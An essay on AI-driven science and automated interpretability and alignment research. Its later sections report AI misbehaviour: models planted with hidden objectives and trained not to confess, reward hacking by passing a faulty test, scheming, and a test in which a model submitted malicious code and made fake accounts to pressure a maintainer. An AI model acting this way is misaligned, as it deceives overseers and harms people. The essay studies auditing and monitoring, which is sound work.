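In modular addition, numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right but failed on the rest, as if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

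The team found that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency k. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps:

1. The network looks up the coordinates of both numbers, cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them using a textbook identity, cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb), and the matching identity for the sine.
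3. For each possible answer c, the output layer rotates back by c to get cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), and adds up the results from all the circles.

A cosine is never more than 1, and all of these equal 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113. The right answer therefore gets the highest total. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, three of the possible answers score as follows:

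| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Circle 14 can hardly tell 45 from 37, but circles 35 and 52 count against 45, so it finishes well behind. (The real network gives some circles more weight than others, which the table ignores.)

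Labelling alone could have produced a correct list here. Of the network's 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, so an automated labeller might have written "responds in waves of frequency 14" for one and "frequency 52" for another. The theory explains two things such a list would not: how those neurons relate to each other and why the network needs more than one frequency. It is also compact, since five cosine terms account for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Interventions supported the theory too. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output seriously damaged its performance, while removing everything except those frequencies cut its loss by 70%.

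The theory also explained grokking. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. They found that the network built the circular algorithm gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large connection strengths, removed what the network had memorized. In line with this, networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty did not grok.

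### A different algorithm for the same sums

The theory was right about the network it described, but not about every network that adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm described above. On a 12-hour clock, it turns 10 + 3 into 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. The second step requires multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues trained a similar network with fixed attention, it learned a different algorithm.

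This network takes the average of the two points, which lies somewhere inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, the averages fall on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the average is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices, so the team named the algorithm the Pizza. On each circle, it gives the answer c a score of

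|cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both come to 1, and the Clock should be equally confident about them. The Pizza should be less confident about 10 + 3, because its first factor is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. For 1 and 7, which are directly opposite each other, the average is the centre of the circle and the factor is zero, so this circle gives no answer.

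The network with fixed attention behaved as the Pizza formula predicts. When the team restricted it to a single circle, the formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Its accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used both. Several explanations of one small XOR network had fitted every test equally well, but the Clock and Pizza explanations predict different results for an experiment anyone can run.

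It then looked as if each kind of network might need its own theory. An attempt to explain modular addition and permutations with one algorithm had also failed when other researchers reverse-engineered the permutation networks and found a different mechanism. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed a more abstract account that includes both the Clock and the Pizza. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder rules out most candidates, and together they leave one. According to McCracken and colleagues, each frequency in a network similarly narrows down the possible sums, though less sharply, and the Clock and the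 Pizza are two ways of doing this.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If n is the modulus and the frequencies are random, then m frequencies are enough when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Here ρ is the probability of success, and δ is how far the right answer's score must exceed every other answer's, as a fraction of the right answer's score. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 4 frequencies for a modulus of 113 and 6 for a modulus ten times as large. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The proof assumes that every neuron follows a cosine of one frequency, an assumption they had to confirm by experiment.

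Researchers have since found related mechanisms elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the theory to redesign networks, restricting them to circular representations so that they should be able to skip the memorization phase. No list of neuron labels has led to as much as this one explanation of a toy network.

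### Which steps needed a person?

According to the paper by Nanda and colleagues, Tom Lieberum built a minimal version of the network, without one of the usual components, and noticed surprising waves in its activations. Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights, with a lot of manual effort. Research agents could now do much of what came after Lieberum's observation, such as fitting cosines to hundreds of neurons, removing frequencies and repeating the analysis on other networks. A language model would also easily recognize a trigonometric identity from a school textbook.

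Choosing the right mathematical description is harder to automate, as later work on multiplication shows. When researchers used the method for addition to analyse networks that had learned to multiply with a modulus, they found a mixture of all frequencies and suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mixture came from the method. With a modulus of 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 3² = 2, 3³ = 6 and 3⁵ = 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies stood out, and the network turned out to be adding exponents.

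An agent could have found this by trying every standard transform and keeping the one that gave the simplest description. That would work for arithmetic, where mathematicians can list a fairly short set of candidates. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a program that searches among poor descriptions has the same problem BACON would have had with the wrong columns. It's also hard to test today's agents on modular addition because the answer appears throughout the literature they learned from. A better test would use a task whose structure nobody has published.

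### What AlphaFold predicts

Some scientists doubt that a theory is always necessary if the predictions are good enough. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. AlphaFold compares a protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences from other organisms and predicts the positions of its atoms. In an international contest in 2020, its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

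Biologists had also hoped to learn how the chain finds its shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible arrangements. It can't try them all, since many proteins fold in less than a second. AlphaFold predicts the final shape, but not the route to it or how long folding takes. It also often misses the effect of a single mutation that makes a protein unstable, which is a serious weakness if an explanation should let us predict what would happen if something were different.

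However, AlphaFold's predictions have helped scientists understand other things. Researchers combined its predicted structures with microscope images to work out much of the structure of the nuclear pore, an assembly of about a thousand proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. The shape of an enzyme can show how it holds on to a molecule, even if nobody knows how the enzyme folded. Some evidence also suggests that AlphaFold has learned an approximate rule for which shapes are physically plausible. If so, interpretability researchers might be able to extract part of a theory of folding from the network.

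A machine that only predicted the effects of changes to a language model would be similarly useful. But someone would still have to find the few principles behind its predictions to say anything about a model it had no data on.

### Kosmos and the problem of synthesis

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says it is commonplace for AI to make predictions from scientific data, as AlphaFold does. It puts systems that make discoveries with little human guidance in a separate category that is still gaining traction. One such system, Edison Scientific's Kosmos, tries to get from data to an explanation by itself.

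A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal. For up to 12 hours, its agents analyse the data, read papers and record their findings in a shared summary, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. In an average run, the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes reports that cite code or a paper for every statement.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had outside experts check 102 statements from three reports. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves. The published percentages imply these counts:

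| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements, which combine results into an interpretation, are the closest to theory. There are only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but the accuracy gap between synthesis and data analysis is probably real. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. It also makes overly strong claims and invents measures that may be statistically sound but are hard to interpret.

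In one run, for example, Kosmos received measurements from the brains of mice whose body temperature had dropped in a way that protects against injury. It correctly found that the cooled brains seemed to be recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its numbers almost exactly matched those of an unpublished human analysis. The calculations were sound, but Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making new building blocks. That conclusion needed a different experiment, because the data recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it.

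In a more successful run, Kosmos investigated why certain neurons are especially vulnerable in ageing brains. It found that these neurons lose the proteins that keep a particular molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. On the outside, this molecule triggers immune cells to eat the neuron. Kosmos also found that genes for detecting and eating such cells were more active in nearby immune cells. It combined the two findings into a mechanism that the scientists who collected the data had not thought of. A second dataset from mice showed the same pattern, though more weakly. The evidence is still only correlational, since nobody has yet restored the missing proteins to see whether the neurons survive.

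White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, describe a rebuilt version that writes its own tools and can discuss the work with a scientist as it works, which the original could not. They give no new accuracy figures, so the 58% describes a 2025 system and may well underestimate current ones. A more lasting problem is that no automated method could reliably determine whether a claim was accurate, new and important, according to Mitchener and colleagues. A typical report contained three or four findings with about 25 claims each, and an expert had to check them.

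### What machines proved in autumn 2026

In mathematics, a program can check whether an argument is correct, and AI systems have recently done far more than find patterns. One example involves 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points, it takes about n³ steps. Decades of attempts produced only slight improvements, so computer scientists adopted the hypotheses that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

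In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with running-time exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude had discovered the algorithm. It has almost no practical value, because even for a billion numbers the lower exponent reduces the work by less than 2%, and the overhead is enormous. The result matters because it shows that a barrier many researchers had believed in does not exist.

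Earlier work had shown that both problems can be solved by computing only some of the entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. A known fast method computes the whole product through a branching series of smaller multiplications. The new algorithm follows only the branches needed for the wanted entries, which saves work because different entries share many branches. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other mathematical identities, but had not got them to work.

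Within weeks, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a simpler proof that makes the sharing explicit. In the smallest case, an entry of the matrix product is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, which normally takes two multiplications. The new rule instead adds six products that many entries share and subtracts one used only for this entry. If each shared product serves 100 entries, an entry requires 1 + 6/100 = 1.06 products on average. Applying the rule repeatedly to larger matrices increases the saving. A large group of AI agents explored possible simplifications, while Karingula and Lovett directed the work and refined the proof with further AI tools.

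Few people would call this pattern finding. The algorithm works on every input, and the proof shows why. Claude supplied the new idea, but the result had unusually wide consequences because of theory that people had already built. For decades, researchers had been proving that if one problem had a fast solution, others would too, mainly to show that the problems were hard. When one of the problems turned out to be easier than they thought, the same proofs gave faster algorithms for many others, including comparing tree-shaped data and finding a network's most central point.

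Alman and Vassilevska Williams also did more than check the answer. They simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm. With Claude, they had also produced versions with slightly better exponents, but these were much more complicated, and they left them out because they judged that readers would find them harder to understand.

### Can this work without proofs?

Mathematicians can accept a machine's result long before they understand how the machine reached it. According to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 88 hours after they started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages on that problem alone, which would take more than ten months to read at one every ten seconds, day and night. Nobody had to read them to know that the proof was right, because another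 model translated it into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The translation and checking took 17 hours. Claude had also used Lean to check the main results on 3SUM and shortest paths.

Interpretability has no program that can check most of its claims. Someone has to state a claim exactly before a program can check it, and "this attention head copies names" doesn't specify which names, in which texts, or how often the head may fail. The mathematicians also started with questions that experts had stated precisely and agreed were important, while interpretability researchers don't agree on which units to use.

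Parts of the field could still benefit from automated proof, because a neural network is a mathematical object and an AI system could prove theorems about it. For the network that adds modulo 113, a program can run all 12,769 sums. McCracken and colleagues' formula is a theorem about idealized neurons, and a machine might have been able to find and prove it. Experiments were then needed to show that real networks come close to the ideal. Probably the same will be true of larger models, where machines will be able to handle more of the proofs but linking them to the real network will require evidence.

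Predictions about networks that don't exist yet could partly serve as a proof checker. An agent would submit its theory and predict, for example, how many frequencies a network will use for a modulus that nobody has tried. A program would then train the network and count them. The agent couldn't have fitted its theory to the answer. This test could be repeated thousands of times with small networks, which take little compute to train. The largest language models are too expensive to train just to test a theory, so the success in mathematics will probably carry over to toy networks first.

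### Getting the knowledge to people

In 2022 the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues drew on de Regt's account of understanding to distinguish three roles AI can play in science. As a computational microscope, it reveals things people could not otherwise observe, and people explain them. As a source of inspiration, it suggests surprising ideas that people then develop. As an agent of understanding, it reaches a new insight itself and can pass it on to human experts.

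Machine-written neuron labels and AlphaFold's structures fit the role of microscope. Claude's algorithm was at least an inspiration, since two experts extended it. Krenn and colleagues proposed a test for whether a machine is an agent of understanding. The machine teaches a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. The machine passes if the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations.

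Krenn also thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He calls this a "dystopia of future science", though he thinks other tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind and her colleagues tried to teach people chess concepts from AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself and plays better than any person. The researchers looked for concepts in its activations and kept those that another AI system could learn from examples and that human games did not already contain. They gave four grandmasters puzzles in which the best move depended on one of these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and then tested them on new puzzles. Newsroom America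 reports that the players improved, and that their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas behind the moves. It is hard to say how complete this understanding was. Comparing these players with grandmasters who had practised on other difficult positions would show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from a network something nobody had put into words. The magazine's article doubts that the method would work in most sciences, which have no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. But interpretability has an equivalent, because a researcher can study an explanation, predict what a network will do after a new intervention, and run the network to check the prediction.

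Most scientists need to explain their reasoning to each other as well as get better at solving puzzles. Interpretability can sometimes provide an explanation they can share. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns zigzag paths that never drop below their starting level, and a rule that turns each one into another. By studying the inside of a trained model, the researchers extracted an explicit algorithm that other mathematicians can read, check and use without the network.

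## Using automated interpretability in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, even in situations that nobody foresaw. Explanations of networks could help with several parts of it. Some researchers want to reduce a failure they already know about, such as a model's tendency to flatter users. Others want to predict what a training run will do to a model, find out why a model did something harmful last week, or discover whether it has an unwanted goal that nobody has thought to look for. Machines can take over more of a task when someone can tell whether they have succeeded, and these tasks differ a lot in that respect:

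| Task | What counts as success | How researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure | The failure becomes rarer and nothing else gets worse | Run benchmarks |
| Predicting the effects of training | The trained model behaves as predicted | Train the model and test it for the behaviours they think of |
| Explaining an incident | The explanation predicts what the model would have done in other circumstances | Replay the incident with changes |
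| Finding an unwanted goal nobody has specified | The goal is real, and nothing worse remains | Confirm what they find, but not that they have found everything |

### Reducing failures that have a benchmark

Automated research has gone furthest with known failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten of them in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, including deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring.

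Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

For example, a model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by working only on the easiest benchmark.

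The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark and in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that uses one model to generate scenarios and test another over several turns. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimized only a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. The results therefore depended on the researchers choosing several different benchmarks for each failure, which they had checked by reading examples and model responses by hand.

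For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours developing ideas, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The setup strongly favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct comparison. Still, it shows that a long search guided by a score can beat an expert's best guess. The agents also cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

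Another experiment tested whether human ideas at least make a good starting point. In 30 runs, the agents first had to implement a researcher's idea, which they could then improve or abandon. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, perhaps because a poor start matters little when an agent gets a score after every attempt. But all the agents read the same published research and mostly followed it, so the result doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique.

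The fixes may also have done some harm. The team rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for some general ability fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 test prompts, a method failed on instruction-following only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed.

Interpretability played only a small part in these results. On jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to the activation direction that corresponds to refusal, which interpretability researchers had found earlier. Most of the other methods trained a model on its own selected or corrected answers. This fits the advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to begin with simple methods. If a fix works on a benchmark, people can use it without knowing why it works, although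 an explanation might reveal where it will stop working.

The agents can also work on models slightly more capable than themselves. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and reached 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

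### Research that is hard to supervise

An earlier project shows that an alignment problem can have a clear score and still require difficult human judgment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered, with 1 for a model as good as one trained on correct answers. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. But the score required correct answers, which people would not have in that future, so someone still has to judge whether the methods would work there.

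Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why judgments of this kind are dangerous to automate. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can't define exactly what a bus looks like, but they can reliably tell whether a photograph shows one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one may be such a task. The researchers who rated safety proposals for TASTE were making similar judgments.

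The most important example is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps people produce this assessment for the next one. If people deploy a model because of a mistaken assessment, that model may then help assess its successor. Honest mistakes would be enough to cause this, even if no agent deliberately sabotaged the research.

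People make mistakes in alignment research too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect machine mistakes to be harder to find. One reason is that developers train models to produce work that people approve of. If a draft contains 100 errors and reviewers would notice 80 of them, training that removes those 80 leaves a report that looks perfect but still has 20 errors. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test might see the name and realize it is being tested. More capable agents could base their conclusions on arguments that no person can follow.

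In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers can't rely on later correction if they discover their mistake only by deploying a dangerous model. This argument is strong for the final decision to deploy, but much weaker for most interpretability findings. A wrong neuron label does no harm until someone relies on it, and anyone can retest it before then.

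### Auditing models with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well investigators find hidden goals by planting one in a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model came to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things that training had not rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, using SAEs and other methods.

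Anthropic later gave this task to an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

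This is a big improvement, but smaller than one might hope. If each run independently has a 13% chance of finding the goal, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Either the agents tended to miss the goal for the same reasons, or some found it and the correct answer got lost when the findings were pooled.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, which made 56 models. An agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run it could submit up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge found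 the planted behaviour among them. This rule is generous, because a real investigator wouldn't know which guess was right and would need to follow up all of them.

An agent that could only chat with the target model succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to more than 50% without looking inside the target. They had another model generate a wide variety of prompts, which made the target more likely to reveal its hidden behavior. One target praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but behaved normally with everyone else. An agent chatting with it had little reason to pretend to work at Anthropic. The most useful tool had the target write messages as if it were the user. Because the target had seen many Anthropic researchers as users in training, some of these messages introduced the writer as one. When the agent sent those messages back, the target responded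 with praise.

Interpretability tools gave mixed results but helped a lot in a few cases. In one set of models, an agent that could only chat with the models never discovered that they opposed AI regulation. A sparse autoencoder listed the features that were most active across 50 ordinary prompts, and several concerned AI governance and safety policy. The agent guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation and confirmed this with further questions. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised the success rate for this behaviour from 0% to 88% in one set of models. But on other behaviours their answers were often too vague to help. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which tools of this kind gave agents no clear benefit.

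The low scores may be due as much to how the agents used the tools as to the tools themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained the answer, and found that agents often failed even when it did. Agents typically used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. They followed false leads, such as when a tool meant to make the target more honest produced signs of misbehaviour that wasn't real. Sometimes they saw the planted behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. Agents searching for SAE features had made a similar mistake when they ran the right experiment but disregarded the result. A better agent might therefore find much more with the same tools.

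### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Auditing scores depend heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. In AuditBench, models that learned a behaviour from invented documents were much easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models confessed about 51% of the time and the conversation-trained models about 9%. Testing an auditing agent on only one kind of model could give a very misleading idea of how good the agent is.

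The benefit of interpretability tools varies too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. All three interpretability tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but when the bias concerned age, steering reduced the auditor's score by 0.21. The more often a model's outputs stated its bias, the better the auditor did without access to the model's internals (correlation 0.79). This is a reason to worry about flaws that a model's outputs never state.

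A planted flaw may also leave unusually clear traces in the network. Researchers usually plant one by briefly training an ordinary model further on a narrow set of examples. An auditor who has both versions can subtract the old connection strengths from the new ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes are so concentrated that keeping only the largest pattern in each table of differences isolates the planted behaviour. A flaw that developed over months of varied training might be spread among thousands of harmless changes, and there might be no earlier version without it to compare against.

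In other ways, planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench models were trained not to confess their flaws, whereas a model with a natural flaw might describe it to anyone who asked. So the scores aren't necessarily an upper limit on how well agents would do in a real audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones, which seems right.

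The tests would be more informative if they included ordinary models and used behaviour that wasn't planted. Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the agent is penalised very little for false alarms. In a test of a human auditor working with an automated agent, Anthropic hid two ordinary models among three trained to sabotage. This design can also measure how often an auditor wrongly flags an ordinary model. *Would this change your answer?* avoids planted flaws by using counterfactual experiments on behaviour that arose naturally. An agent predicts an experiment's outcome with and without a tool, and the tool's value is how much it improves the predictions. Researchers can get the right answer by running the experiment, though they still have to think of it.

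### Where checking could be automatic

Predictions of this kind also support an argument that interpretability is among the easier parts of alignment research to automate. Agents would invent interpretability methods, and a program would score each method by how much it helped with other tasks. A good task would have an answer that takes a lot of computing to find from the model's behaviour alone, but that a program can check quickly. One example is estimating how well a model could do on an exam with the best possible prompt. A long search for good prompts would give a reference answer, which the program could use to score any number of methods.

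Agents might write a separate trick for each task, so the program would test their methods on tasks that weren't used to develop them. A second agent would attempt each new task with and without the method, and the reward would depend on how much the method improved accuracy and reduced computing time. For example, if a search for the best prompt takes 1,000 hours of computing, a method that gives an equally good estimate in 100 hours should score highly.

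On this argument, automation would help much less with problems that have no such score. For instance, a corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down, but much of the research on corrigibility tries to work out exactly what that should mean, so nobody can write down the score in advance. A language model judge wouldn't solve this, because agents that optimize its scores will learn what it mistakenly approves of.

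Methods developed on measurable tasks might still help with some tasks that aren't measurable. A method that identifies what a model can do might also distinguish a model that deliberately does badly from one doing its best. The method would be less likely to detect a plan that takes months to carry out if researchers had only tested it on short texts.

Agents could also score well without understanding the network, by producing separate predictors that do well on the held-out tasks but share no principle. People would get useful tools, like the probe that predicted a web-browsing agent's errors, but they wouldn't learn how the network works. A penalty for complicated methods might encourage more general explanations, but researchers would first have to decide how to measure complexity, which depends partly on the units of description.

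Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more optimistic about the rest of alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work to test and improve the methods for evaluating research, including methods for detecting scheming. Progress on measurable problems could gradually extend the set of tasks that people can check. For example, agents could use planted flaws to develop a better auditing method, and people could then use that method on models without planted flaws.

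Bowkis and colleagues would reply that someone still has to judge whether the method carries over. This objection is hard to avoid completely, but they also suggest ways to measure such judgment. Researchers could ask agents to predict the outcomes of projects that finished after the agents' training data ended. They could also have one agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time to check. A second agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from those results alone. If the second agent succeeded, the condensed version would cover many facts with few principles, as a good theory should.

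*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would give more of the decisions to subject experts who don't know how AI works internally. A doctor, for example, might ask why a model recommends a treatment, read an explanation in medical terms and request a correction. The system would test explicit hypotheses about the model's internals, make the change and predict its side effects. The doctor is well placed to notice that the model relies on a medically irrelevant fact, but she can't tell whether a sensible explanation describes the network correctly, so the system's own tests would have to establish that. The paper is a research agenda with eight research questions and proposed experiments, so it is a plan rather than evidence that the system would work.

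### Anthropic's move towards incidents and monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. Anthropic's two main priorities are to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and how training generalizes.

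Monitoring has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The best tools in AuditBench worked by getting a model to reveal its behaviour in text, so if future models reveal less, tools that read activations may become more valuable even if they don't improve.

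Incidents involving AI models have also created work for interpretability researchers. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. To check whether the model had done this because it thought the project wasn't real, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. It reported in October that the attack rate did not fall. This is good evidence that the model's behavior didn't depend on thinking the project was fake, though the model may not have believed what it was told. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the situation drove its decision. An agent could replay an incident hundreds of times with small changes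 and use interpretability tools to look for signs that the model regarded the target as real.

The team also wants to understand how training generalizes. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The automated researchers' success on unseen benchmarks is compatible with this, because those benchmarks tested the same failure in a new setting, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks. A fix can pass a test like theirs and still affect only a small part of a deployed model's behaviour.

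If researchers could predict from a model's internals how broadly a fix would generalize, they could choose better training before spending months on it. This is a promising task for agents because each prediction can be checked against the result of a training run. The check would be incomplete, however, since nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter after deployment.

### Why many agents are not many checks

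*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a good reason not to treat agreement among agents as evidence, even if a laboratory assigns thousands of them to any of these tasks. In its experiments, agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could write correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

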